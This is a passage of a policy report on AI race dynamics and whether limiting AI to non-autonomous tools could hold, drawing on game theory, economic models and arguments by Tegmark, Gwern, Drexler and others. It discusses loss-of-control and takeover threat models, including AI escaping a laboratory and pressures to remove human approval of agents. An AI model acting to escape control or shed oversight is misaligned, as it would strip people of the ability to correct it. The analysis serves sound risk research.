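They argue in a footnote that there is no race without a decisive strategic advantage, because a race needs a finish line. Ordinary economic competition has none, so nobody is in a "GDP race". Losing would also be much less frightening, since the winner couldn't dominate everyone else and the losers might catch up.

If they are right, a mutual tool limit would end the race as long as no tool conferred such an advantage. But they define racing more narrowly than this discussion does, counting only actors whose decisions about AI are driven mainly by the goal of reaching AGI first. Two companies that skimp on testing every year to protect their market share are also giving up safety to stay ahead, even without a finish line. The argument is therefore a good reason to expect a limit to remove the most frightening motive for racing, but not to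 expect corner-cutting to stop.

Katzke and Futerman make a similar point about military advantage, arguing that superintelligence would be decisive only if it arrived as a sudden leap and could defeat an enemy's nuclear deterrent. If capability improved gradually, other states could keep up, or intervene before it was too late. They also think that several superhuman but narrow systems might together bring economic benefits similar to AGI's, and that a state might gain more from spreading AI through its economy than from developing it first. This supports the premise that tools are a good substitute, although how much economic benefit a tool limit would sacrifice is a separate dispute.

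A tool limit is hardest to keep in the cases where it would do the most good. The more AGI offers beyond what tools can do, the more a limit shrinks the prize, but only while everyone keeps to it, and the first state to cheat gains that same advantage. If AGI offers little that tools don't, rivals already have little to race for and a limit changes little.

#### Doubts about a decisive advantage

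Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner would get a decisive advantage in any case. If AI advances through a long series of capability levels, an actor at level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15 but not rivals at level 29. It would therefore need a large lead, which is hard to build. Catching up is cheaper than pushing ahead, partly because a follower can train its own model on the outputs of the leader's. Spies can also steal a model. They rate AI companies' security at two or three on a five-point scale, where five means able to resist top-priority operations by the most capable states. Military strength also depends on producing weapons in large numbers, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow. A state that saw itself falling hopelessly behind could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

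An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, might put the leader far enough ahead to gain a decisive advantage. But it would also make it more likely that nobody controlled the leading system, and a decisive advantage requires someone to control it. The paper treats the question as open, since better training algorithms, for instance, might let a leader pull away.

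They use a series of payoff tables to show how their arguments change the game. The payoffs to one side, at each stage, are:

| After taking into account | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| The dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubts about a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| The benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

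Only the order of the numbers is meant to matter. In the third row, racing alone is worth the same as mutual restraint, and racing is still better if the rival races, so a cautious government would race. Holding back does not become the best reply to a rival that holds back until the fourth row, which adds value to cooperation. On these numbers, doubts about the prize are not enough to make restraint the best reply. A larger drop in the value of racing alone would be enough, since at 2 it would be worth less than mutual restraint at 3, even without the added value of cooperation. Whether a tool limit would lower the value that far depends on whether a state that broke the limit could still reach AGI.

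### Persuading both sides that nobody wins

Katzke and Futerman give the most developed version of the other idea, that AGI is a worthless prize. Supporters of racing believe that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that these same beliefs are reasons not to race.

If superintelligence could neutralize a nuclear deterrent, a nuclear-armed rival would have reason to attack the project before it finished. If the technology could overpower the world's armies, losing control of it would threaten the state that built it. A decisive advantage requires rapid growth in capability, which is also when control is hardest. Even if the state kept control, the few people who commanded the system could overpower their own government. A state would have to avoid all three dangers to gain anything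 from the technology.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which draws on their paper, adds that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war. It argues that people probably cannot usefully predict whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, and compares the attempt to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them.

Katzke and Futerman consider the race a trust dilemma because of these dangers. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. The same calculation on the last row of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoffs gives a threshold of one in three. Neither paper calculates these thresholds, and the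 payoffs are only illustrative, but they show that states need less trust in each other when mutual restraint is more attractive.

#### When a frightened state still races

Katzke and Futerman also explain how a state could know that AGI might destroy humanity and build it anyway. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers Chinese domination as bad as losing control, it will see building as the smaller risk and go ahead.

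Their example can be made more general. Let L be the chance that whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it, q the chance that the rival builds it if this state holds back, and h how bad domination is compared with losing control. Assume that a state that races is sure to finish first. It will then race whenever

L < qh / (1 − q + qh).

The formula gives these limits on the risk that a state would accept:

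| Chance that the rival builds anyway | Domination half as bad as losing control | Domination equally bad |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 20% |
| 50% | 33% | 50% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% |

If the rival is certain to build, the limit is 100% in both columns. The state races at any risk short of certain disaster, because it expects to bear that risk either way. The formula makes racing look better than it is, since it ignores the chance of losing the race and the added danger of haste. Still, it shows how strong the third premise is. For a state to gain from a ban at home whatever its rivals do, it must think that loss of control is almost certain, or that domination by a rival would be only a little worse than the present.

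One commenter on *The Hopium Wars* made the same objection, that the US and China may each prefer some chance of an uncontrolled AGI to letting the other side take over. The commenter thought Tegmark's plan could work if both sides trusted each other to apply safety standards everywhere, including to secret military projects, but that this would take international cooperation and not just self-interest. The plan could also work if both sides knew that AGI was very likely uncontrollable, and each knew that the other knew it.

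If only one government is convinced that AGI would be ruinous, holding back won't protect it, because its rival can still cause the disaster. Even if both governments are convinced, each may race if it doubts that the other is. Roussel and colleagues say that states act on how dangerous they perceive AI to be, whatever the true danger. But their model gives both states the same estimate of that danger, and they leave differing beliefs to later work.

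Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum partly answer this by arguing that each side's beliefs respond to what the other does. A country that races convinces its rival that racing is necessary, so expecting a race can bring one about. Holding back makes the rival less likely to race, and a country that does so can also use deterrence and offers of cooperation. They decline to say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, because they consider that situation unrealistic. Katzke and Futerman suggest conditional commitments, in which a state promises to hold back if its rival does. A public promise is a weak version, since the only penalties for breaking it are social ones such as lost credibility.

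Fear of AGI can also make a race worse. Another commenter pointed out to Tegmark that some developers expect to be able to study a dangerous AI safely in a laboratory before deciding whether to release it. The more dangerous the AI sounds, the more urgently these developers will want a copy to examine before an enemy has one. Warnings would discourage them only if they also believed that the AI would escape from the laboratory.

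### The case for a democratic lead

Tegmark wrote his essay against the "entente", a strategy that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had described in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. A coalition of democracies would seek a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment away from its adversaries. It would use AI to achieve military superiority while sharing AI's benefits with countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. Isolated adversaries would eventually find it better to stop competing and accept the same bargain. Amodei hoped the result might be an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently in the stronger position.

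There are good arguments for the entente. Its supporters can accept that AI could escape control, and Tegmark himself says that they do but predict they will avoid it. A larger lead can give the leader more room for precautions, as it does in some of the race models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also report an argument that slowing down would not improve safety much, because alignment researchers need advanced systems to study and could use them as research assistants. Most importantly, the entente doesn't depend on an adversary's good faith. If China's leaders secretly continued to build agents, a coalition that had kept to tools would be vulnerable, while one that had scaled quickly would still have its lead.

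The commenter Noosphere89 thought the central disagreement was about whether loss of control or permanent authoritarianism is the greater danger. Noosphere89 said Amodei put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% to 25%, and guessed that he would put the chance of lasting authoritarianism at 50% to 75% if nobody intervened. Anyone who held those views could agree with most of Tegmark's warnings and still race.

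Tegmark replied that building AGI would be crazy even for someone who thought authoritarianism far more likely than extinction, if there was no convincing plan for keeping control of it. He expected both countries to keep developing increasingly powerful tools instead. They would presumably remain in today's state of mutually assured destruction, in which neither has an incentive to try to conquer the other. He also thought China's leaders seemed more worried about extinction than Western leaders, though Noosphere89 considered the evidence for that fairly weak.

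Another reader showed where the two sides part company by splitting the probability in two:

P(permanent authoritarianism) = P(permanent authoritarianism, if people keep control of AI) × P(people keep control of AI)

If both sides put the first factor at 70%, someone who thinks people have a 90% chance of keeping control would put the chance of permanent authoritarianism at 63%, while someone who puts control at 10% would put it at 7%. They fear authoritarianism equally and disagree only about control. Tegmark's reply would convince people who already doubt that anyone will keep control, but they had little reason to support the entente anyway. For everyone else, the dispute still depends on the first premise. Tegmark also assumes that military tools would leave nuclear deterrence intact.

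Katzke and Futerman have a better answer because they grant that control might succeed. They agree that dominance by a democratic United States would be preferable to dominance by China or Russia. But they argue that a superintelligence built in a hurry and in secret would give one company, one project leader or part of the security services so much power that democracy would survive only as long as those people wanted it to.

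They also doubt that a state could gain a comfortable lead. A state can race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals haven't realised what superintelligence means, if it can hide its progress from them, or if they think they might win. The first condition contradicts the reason for racing, and they consider secrecy unlikely for a project of that size. If rivals think they might win, the contest is too close for the leader to spend time on safety. Rivals will keep up by stealing the leader's research if they can, and will have more reason to attack if they can't.

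These arguments make the alternative to a tool limit look worse. In a trust dilemma, that means a state needs less trust in its rivals before it holds back, though it doesn't prove that those rivals would keep the limit.

### Starting with national rules

Tegmark's sequence of national standards, harmonisation and joint pressure relies on an analogy with drugs and aircraft. Countries regulate these to protect their own citizens, then find it useful to share information with foreign regulators and make exports easier. Because AGI is so dangerous, its standards would cover development as well as sale, like those for bioengineering work that could start a pandemic. Joint pressure from the US and China would later stop companies from moving to countries with weak or corrupt governments.

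The analogy with drug regulation fails at one important point, because a country that permitted AGI might gain power over its neighbours, or believe that it would, while a country that approves an unsafe drug gains no such power and mostly harms its own patients. A government could also set strict standards for consumer products while a military laboratory continued in secret. National self-interest can lead governments to write the first rules, but whether they would keep to them after suspecting a rival of cheating depends on what each government believes about AGI.

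Tegmark seems to recognise this. He says self-interest hasn't yet led American and Chinese leaders to limit AI to tools because they don't fully understand the payoffs. He blames a well-funded disinformation campaign, which he compares to those for tobacco and asbestos. On this account, his plan begins with changing minds in both governments.

### Positions by late 2026

The campaign has since narrowed its focus to superintelligence. In October 2025 Tegmark and Aguirre's Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing it until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could do so safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. Because the statement doesn't cover less capable agents, it fits the argument of *Control Inversion* better than a general tool limit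 would. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objected that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. It cited Alibaba's chief executive, who had announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

Aguirre and Dung had become more explicit about the obstacles by May 2026, when they joined Roussel and colleagues in modelling a moratorium on superintelligence. In July 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had denied that a race to AGI was under way, on the grounds that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were free to download. The 2026 paper describes geopolitics as still dominated by competition and says the room for a moratorium "currently appears limited", though the group thinks the right conditions may be closer than people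 assume. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, the group calls it "a separate question" whether those conditions hold today.

Amodei has moved further from his earlier position, at least on speed. The coalition he proposed in 2024 was meant to scale quickly. In September 2026, according to the news agency ANI, he used *We Must Pace the Frontier* to call for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. None of these steps would forbid agents, and democracies could take all of them and still try to stay ahead of China.

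## What developers and economies would give up by forgoing agents

A company or state that breaks a tool limit could gain whatever it gave up by keeping to tools, so the more it gives up, the more tempting it is to cheat. In the extension of the moratorium model described earlier, a permanent tool limit held at C = 1 only if a tools-only world gave each state at least about 70% of the value of a safe win. A tools-only world would easily meet that threshold if tools could do nearly everything agents can, but probably not if they left an economy at a fraction of its possible size.

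The loss also depends on whether competitors accept the same limit. A software company that forgoes agents earns nothing from them either way, but it also loses customers if its competitors still sell them.

### How much a person slows the work

Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that developers and economies would give up a lot by forgoing agents. In his view, agents learn better than tools and also work faster because they don't have to wait for a person.

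The argument about speed applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about processes in which only some steps get faster. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. However large s becomes, the result never exceeds 1/(1 − p).

Consider a ten-hour task in which an AI works for nine hours and a person then spends one hour checking and approving the result. Here p = 0.9, so the task can never run more than ten times faster while the person keeps that hour. Without the approval step, there is no such ceiling:

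| Speed of the AI | Time with approval | Time without approval |
|---|---|---|
| As now | 10 hours | 9 hours |
| 2 times faster | 5.5 hours | 4.5 hours |
| 10 times faster | 1.9 hours | 54 minutes |
| 100 times faster | 65 minutes | 5.4 minutes |

If AI were twice as fast as it is now, dropping a person's one-hour approval would save 18% of the time a task takes. If AI were 100 times faster, dropping it would save about 92%, because the approval would still take an hour and would be nearly all of the delay. A rule limiting AI to non-autonomous tools would therefore get harder to keep as the permitted tools improved.

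Gwern's example is high-frequency trading. If the person overseeing a trading program accounts for half of the delay in each decision, speeding up the program can never make the firm trade more than twice as fast. He calls that a crippling disadvantage, and thinks firms will eventually replace the overseer with an AI, even one that is worse in many other respects, as long as it is faster or cheaper.

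People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", each competitor is a person with a chess program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players who weren't grandmasters were doing well by letting the program do most of the playing and choosing among its suggestions. From about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick. He expects people who supervise capable systems to lose the skill to check them, as drivers do when they follow satellite navigation.

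But Amdahl's law can also support the case for tools. In an invented example, a drug project takes 100 days: 60 for laboratory tests, 30 for computer work and 10 for human review. An infinitely fast AI would cut this to 70 days with human review and 60 without it. Dropping the review would make the project only 17% faster, because the laboratory tests would still take 60 days.

A company can also hire more reviewers. Ten people who each spend an hour per task can approve ten tasks an hour, so the cost of keeping people involved is mostly their wages. This suits a law firm with hundreds of contracts to check. But each task still takes an hour to approve, so extra reviewers don't help a trader who has to react within microseconds or an army under attack.

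### Learning from chosen data

Gwern considers his second argument more important. He thinks a system that chooses its own data and computation will become more intelligent than one that passively receives them, so a tool would be worse than an agent even at answering questions.

An image classifier trained on 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat may learn to label everything a dog. A system that could request more cat photographs would do better with the same total number. The gain can be very large, as in a standard toy problem where a program has to find the point on a line where one category ends and another begins. With randomly chosen examples, it needs on the order of 1/ε of them to locate the point to within a fraction ε of the line's length. If it can choose each example, it can halve the remaining interval each time and needs only about log₂(1/ε). For an accuracy of 0.1%, that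 means roughly 1,000 random examples or 10 chosen ones.

Some skills hardly appear in passive data. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip anything, so a record of its movements contains very few successes to learn from. An arm that tries its best guess, sees what happens and tries again can improve. Gwern also cites AlphaGo, which reached the level of a professional player by learning to predict the moves in human games of Go, but became superhuman only after playing against itself.

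He finds the same advantage at every stage of building an AI. Systems work better if they can decide which parts of an input to focus on, how long to compute, when to consult a database and how to set up their own training. But they are harder to build and may need much more computation to train.

But most of these choices would be legal under a tool limit. Gwern counts a network's choice to focus on part of a sentence as an action, but that choice changes nothing outside the computer. AlphaGo played millions of games without acting on the world, and Aguirre gives it as an example of a safe tool. Developers could still train a tool by reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trying things and receiving rewards, as long as the trials took place in a game or simulation.

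The argument is stronger where useful data come only from the real world. An agent can run an experiment, see a surprising result and immediately design the next experiment, while a tool has to recommend each one and wait for someone to run it. Developers would therefore probably give up more by keeping to tools in robotics, laboratory science and online business than in mathematics or programming, where a computer can check many answers automatically.

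### The superset argument

Gwern also offers what he calls a "trivial proof" that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can do everything a tool does, since it can choose to take no action except communicating. Call the behaviours open to a tool T and those open to an agent G. Because G contains everything in T,

best result in G ≥ best result in T.

Where acting doesn't help, the agent refrains and ties with the tool. Where acting does help, it wins.

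He says this depends on the agent having enough data to learn when to stop acting and planning far enough ahead to benefit from its experiments. An agent that fails to learn when to hold back can do worse than a tool without the option to act. A buyer would also need some way to know that an agent behaving like a tool will continue to do so.

Even when those conditions hold, the proof shows only that an agent can match or beat a tool, and the advantage could be 0.1% or 1,000%. The proof also covers only a single decision-maker. With two rivals, an additional option can leave both worse off, as in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, where each state gets 0.50 if neither can race and 0.28 once both can. The superset argument gives a company a reason to want agents for itself, but no reason to want its competitors to have them.

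### A model economy with tools and one with agents

Sytsma (2025), in the RAND report *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, estimates what economies would give up by forgoing agents. He compares a Tool World, where AI only assists people, with an Agent World, where AI can replace any worker and copy itself. His tools are also narrow, while his agents amount to AGI, so his estimate combines the loss of generality with the loss of autonomy. A limit that allowed general question-answering systems would therefore cost less than he calculates.

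The two worlds produce goods according to nearly the same equation:

- Tool World: Y = K^α × (A × H)^(1 − α)
- Agent World: Y = K^α × [A × (H + ωN)]^(1 − α)

Y is output, K is physical capital, A is the level of technology and H is the number of human workers. N is the number of AI agents, and ω is how much one agent produces compared with one person. The exponent α is 0.35.

The production side of the argument depends entirely on ωN, the work done by agents. If agents did as much work as all the people combined (ωN = H), output would rise by 57% with the same capital and technology, since 2^0.65 is about 1.57. The number of human workers grows by well under 1% a year, but the number of agents depends on how much computing hardware the economy buys. Sytsma assumes that the price of hardware falls by 15% a year until it reaches 1% of its 2025 level.

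The worlds also differ in research, which raises A. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 1.1 to 1.9 times as productive. In Agent World, AI systems do research themselves, and each counts as 1 to 20 people. Sytsma also assumes in both worlds that new ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, so an economy needs ever more researchers to maintain its rate of progress, and in Agent World it can manufacture them.

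Nobody knows the right values for most of these quantities. Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045, each with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The share of output invested in computing hardware, for instance, varied from 0.3% to 10%, and the number of agents that a given amount of computation could support varied by a factor of 1,000. The results were:

| | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth | Mean output in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
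|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, Agent World's economy in 2045 is 3.55 times the size of Tool World's.

#### The typical run and the average run

The figure of 3.55 gives a poor idea of what usually happens in the simulations. An economy that grows at the median rate of 4.6% for 20 years, compared with one that grows at 2.0%, ends up larger by a factor of

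(1.046 / 1.020)^20 ≈ 1.65.

Even the mean growth rates compound to an Agent World-to-Tool World output ratio of only about 2.1. The average ratio across runs is much higher, at 3.55, because a few runs have explosive growth. In some, Agent World's output in 2045 is several orders of magnitude greater than Tool World's. For example, if nine runs out of ten ended with a ratio of 1.65, the tenth would need a ratio of about 21 to bring the average to 3.55.

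A government's temptation to break a limit would therefore depend on how seriously it took the extreme runs. An economy 65% larger after two decades is a big gain, but not obviously worth a confrontation with a nuclear power. A government that expected explosive growth would have far more reason to cheat.

#### When the gains arrive

In most runs, Agent World only starts to pull away from Tool World after 10 to 15 years, and gains that far off are worth less today. Sytsma calculated that, at a discount rate of 8% a year, Tool World would need extra benefits worth 10% to 23% of its output over the whole period to match Agent World, or 1.2 to 2.8 times one year's GDP. The lower figures apply to more cautious planners, who give less weight to the small chance of an explosion.

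Tools provide between 81% and 91% of the value of agents through 2045, which is above the 70% at which a permanent limit held in the moratorium model. The comparison is loose because the 70% also had to cover the value of not being dominated by a rival. If the difference in growth continued indefinitely after 2045, the benefits needed to offset the cost would rise to between 2.4 and 7.7 times one year's GDP.

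Sytsma also estimated that making agents able to start replicating one year earlier is worth about 60% of a year's GDP in the median run, or roughly 5% for each month. His formula counts all the growth an economy gains by skipping ahead a year, including growth unrelated to agents, so these figures overstate the incentive to rush. The same formula gives about 20% for an economy growing at a steady 2% without any AI, which means agents account for around two-thirds of the median estimate.

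The gains also depend heavily on scale. When agents make up less than a quarter of the research workforce, the economy grows only slightly faster than in Tool World. The difference becomes dramatic when they make up 90% or more. A state that secretly ran a few agents would therefore gain little economically, and a programme large enough to transform the economy would need a lot of hardware.

#### What the model assumes

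Sytsma says it is unsurprising that agents outperform tools, since he defined Tool World as an economy limited by the size of its human population. He also assumes that tools help researchers but don't directly make a programmer, accountant or nurse more productive, so they add only 3% to output by 2045.

His own sources suggest this is too pessimistic. He cites studies in which AI tools raised productivity by between 14% and 60% across various tasks and occupations, but uses them only to set the range for researchers. If tools made every worker in his Tool World equation that much more productive, output would rise by between 9% and 36% before any extra research. This calculation is this report's own, and it overstates the benefit of tools because gains on selected tasks won't carry over to every job. Workers in Agent World would use the tools too, so the gap between the worlds would narrow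 by less than those figures.

Tool World grows faster than Agent World in about 2% of the runs, by about 0.1 percentage points a year. In those runs the agents are inefficient and short of computing power. Gwern's superset argument implies that this should never happen, because an economy with poor agents could use its AI as tools instead. The likely explanation is that the research equation for Agent World adds AI researchers to human ones but leaves out the boost that tools give to people. The 2% is therefore better read as a quirk of the equations than as evidence that agents might be worse.

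Sytsma's most important assumption is that agents are safe because developers have solved the problem of controlling them. He also assumes that economies adjust without unemployment or political backlash. He presents the results as an upper bound on the benefits, to be weighed against risks he doesn't model.

A small risk of disaster is enough to change the answer. Take the least cautious planner in his comparison, who would need 23% more output to be content with tools. Suppose Agent World also carried a probability p of a disaster that destroyed all output from 2025 onwards. For this planner, the risk multiplies the value of Agent World by (1 − p)², so the two worlds are equally good when

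(1 − p)² × 1.23 = 1,

which gives p of about 10%. The moratorium model assumed a 15% risk for a state that won by racing. This is again a calculation made here, and it counts only lost output and not lost lives.

Sytsma models a single advanced economy with no rival. That suits a mutual limit, under which every economy grows at the slower rate. If one state kept to tools while a rival used agents, the same growth rates would also imply how far that state fell behind. At the median rates, a rival that started level would have an economy 13% larger after five years and 29% larger after ten.

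### Arguments that tools are nearly as good

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre writes that "we may lose surprisingly little" of AI's benefits by stopping short of superintelligence. Many of the most capable systems are already narrow, such as those that recognise speech or make scientific predictions. Developers could also combine several AI components with ordinary software to build a general, highly capable system in which no component came close to AGI and people could follow what the whole system was doing.

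He would rather give powerful tools to the millions of existing scientists than build "a million digital geniuses". He accepts that cures for diseases would come later, and calls this "a real cost". But he thinks waiting is better, because people can still build AGI later if they learn to do it safely, and almost everyone would then share the benefits.

The word "almost" matters because some people would die of diseases that a faster programme might have cured. Aguirre doesn't estimate how many, or how much growth the world would lose. His claim is easier to defend because his limit is looser than Sytsma's. He counts some narrow, controllable agents as tools, so an economy under his rules could still have self-driving lorries and automated warehouses.

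#### Bundles of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) argues that AGI agents "offer no compelling value" because people could get the same results from a collection of specialised AI services. One service might translate languages and another design machine parts. General ability would come from a service that develops new services whenever people need them. He calls this arrangement comprehensive AI services.

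On this view, the economy doesn't need a single system that can do everything, just as a city doesn't need one person who can practise every trade. AI could even speed up AI research without an agent in charge. Specialised systems would propose designs, run tests and build better specialised systems, while people set the goals.

If Drexler is right, Gwern's superset argument has little practical importance, because an agent's extra abilities would add little to what the services already provide. Gwern lists Drexler's report among his links as a case for narrow tools winning economically despite the advantages of agency.

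Drexler argues that human oversight need not slow AI research, because people can guide and monitor the process from outside its central loop. In design work, he thinks oversight adds value, since the people who commission a design know what they want from it. He sees little competitive pressure to hand strategic decisions to AI, as opposed to routine ones.

Monitoring from outside the loop avoids the ceiling in Amdahl's law, but a person who watches a process and can stop it does less than a person who approves each step. A process that acts on the world as well as producing designs, with nobody approving its steps, meets the definition of an agent used here. Drexler treats agents as one kind of product among the services and doesn't propose to ban them. His report therefore supports giving up general agents more than it supports keeping a person in charge of every consequential action.

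Someone using the services also has to decide what to do next. People at a hospital or an engineering firm may want to keep making those decisions, but the work is less attractive to an investor who wants income with as little effort as possible. As Gwern puts it, people want the money rather than excellent advice on which stock to buy. Such an investor would pay extra for a system that chose its own projects, even if a bundle of services could carry out each project equally well.

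#### Prediction as the main source of intelligence

Developers first train a language model to predict text from a fixed collection, then adapt it into a chatbot or an agent. In reply to Gwern's claim about learning, the computer scientist Boaz Barak estimated that the first stage took 99.9% of the computation for models like GPT-3.5. He compared the resulting model to a forklift that does the heavy lifting for whatever people attach to it. A developer can't make trillions of small adjustments to a model that has to act and wait for a reward before each one.

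He therefore expects tools and agents to specialise more than compete. Very large predictive models would supply most of the intelligence, and agents would use it for jobs that require action. This argument is a good reply to the idea that a company without agents would fall behind in intelligence itself. The argument has become weaker since GPT-3.5 because developers now put far more computation into reinforcement learning, although much of that training still uses problems whose answers a computer can check.

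Barak accepts that people will build agents and find them useful, and he doesn't think a person always has to approve what they do. He doesn't claim that tools would bring the same economic benefits. If he is right, a company that kept to tools would still have most of what it needed to build an agent, so it would give up less by accepting the limit but could also break it more easily.

### Demand for agents and the evidence so far

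*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says AI companies are trying to make their systems more agentic because it makes business sense and their users want it.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, explain the demand for agents that search, negotiate and buy things on a person's behalf. Much of the work of using a market is learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking that the other side has kept to them. An agent can ask for many quotes at once and keep trying after repeated failures at little extra cost. People will use agents to make better decisions, or to make equally good or slightly worse ones with much less effort. They may also take on projects that would otherwise be too much trouble.

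A tool can provide some of an agent's benefits. Shahidi and colleagues cite one study in which job applicants interviewed by AI had better outcomes than those interviewed by people, and another in which algorithmic help with written applications increased hiring. The AI interviewer acts on an employer's behalf, while the writing aid only advises the applicant. But a tool can't remove most of the effort, because the person still has to make the calls and sign the forms.

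According to Shahidi and colleagues, it is clear why customers would want agents but uncertain how much they will pay for them. When they wrote, agents could already shop and negotiate, though imperfectly. Some customers who pay for an agent would buy a tool if they couldn't have the agent, so even a precise figure for agent sales would overstate what a company would lose under a mutual limit.

Early evidence on productivity favours tools more than the RAND model does. According to Sytsma, studies of the AI systems available when he wrote suggest that these systems complement human workers more than they replace them, which fits Tool World better than Agent World. If agents also mostly complemented workers, he would expect much slower growth in Agent World, because the size of the human workforce would limit growth there too. The studies don't rule out the explosive growth in some of his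 model runs, which depends on agents far more capable than the systems studied.

Companies may adopt agents even if agents have earned little so far, because they fear what their competitors will do with them. That fear would be enough to make a limit hard to keep, since the temptation to break it depends on what companies expect from agents.

### When a small sacrifice still tempts

Agents can benefit a single company much more than they benefit all companies together. A trading firm that reacts a few microseconds before its competitors takes profits that would otherwise have gone to them. If all firms slow down equally, they keep roughly the same profits. Shahidi and colleagues raise a similar possibility for other markets, where it may be rational for each person to adopt an agent but everyone may end up worse off, for example because agents send more applications and offers than anyone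 can handle.

In a hypothetical market shared by two firms, each earns 50 while both limit themselves to tools. If only one adopts agents, it takes customers from the other and earns 70, while the other earns 30. If both adopt agents, they split the market again, but each earns 52 because agents make them slightly more efficient.

| | Firm's own earnings |
|---|---|
| Both keep to tools | 50 |
| It alone adopts agents | 70 |
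| It alone keeps to tools | 30 |
| Both adopt agents | 52 |

The mutual limit costs each firm only 2, so Aguirre would be right that little is lost. But each firm could gain 20 by using agents while its competitor kept to tools, and the competitor would then earn 22 less than if it used agents too. The limit would need a penalty of more than 20 to hold.

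## How a tool can be turned into an agent

The temptation to break a tool limit also depends on how fast a company or state could field agents once it decided to. Programmers can connect a model that only answers questions to software that carries out its answers, perhaps in an afternoon. But a competitive agent usually also requires training a new model that is good at taking actions, which takes far more time and computing power, even with AI tools to help.

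### A model in a loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. By itself it can't open a file or send an email, and it has no access to earlier requests unless somebody includes them in the new one. Software called a scaffold adds these abilities. It gives the model a goal and a list of available actions, carries out the action named in the model's reply, and adds the result to the next input. The loop repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the software reaches its step limit.

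Suppose a village library wants to remind members whose books are due tomorrow. A librarian types this goal into a scaffold that can search the loans database, open a member's record, send an email and leave a note for staff.

1. The scaffold sends the model the goal and the list of four actions. The model replies with a request to search for loans due tomorrow.
2. The scaffold runs the search, finds three members and sends their names back to the model, which asks for their records.
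3. Two of the records contain an email address and one doesn't. The model writes two reminders and asks the scaffold to send them.
4. The scaffold sends the emails and reports that they went out. The model asks it to leave a note for staff to telephone the third member, then replies that the task is complete.

The model only produces text, whether a librarian asks it for advice or a scaffold turns its text into actions. If the scaffold waits for the librarian to approve each action, the system is a tool. If a programmer deletes the line of code that makes the scaffold wait, the system becomes an agent, though a very limited one, without any change to the model.

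### What training has to add

A scaffold can't make the model choose good steps, notice its own mistakes or recognise when to stop. In spring 2023 hobbyists put OpenAI's GPT-4 into loops like this one, using programs such as Auto-GPT and BabyAGI. The loops ran, but the agents often repeated themselves, drifted from the goal or carried on after they had finished.

Simple arithmetic explains much of the trouble. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ:

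| Chance of getting each step right | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | Under 0.01% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

A model that is right 95% of the time is useful as an adviser, because a person can catch the occasional error, but as an agent it would have only an 8% chance of completing a 50-step task. If it learns to catch and repair nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective success rate per step rises to 99.5%, and its chance of completing the task rises to 78%.

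Developers now train models directly to act as agents, using reinforcement learning on long tasks. They put a model into a scaffold, have it attempt a task with many steps, such as repairing a program until it passes its tests, and adjust the model so that successful sequences of actions become more likely. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-4 at about 3.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. METR later lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%, which still leaves more than a seventyfold increase. The newer models are also better in other ways and run in better scaffolds, so the figures don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

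*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can pursue a goal without this training if it is trained only to predict human text and placed inside a suitable scaffold. The user writes the goal into the input, and the model produces what a person with that goal would probably have written. The model then acts about as well as it imitates, and in 2023 models did not imitate people well enough for this to work.

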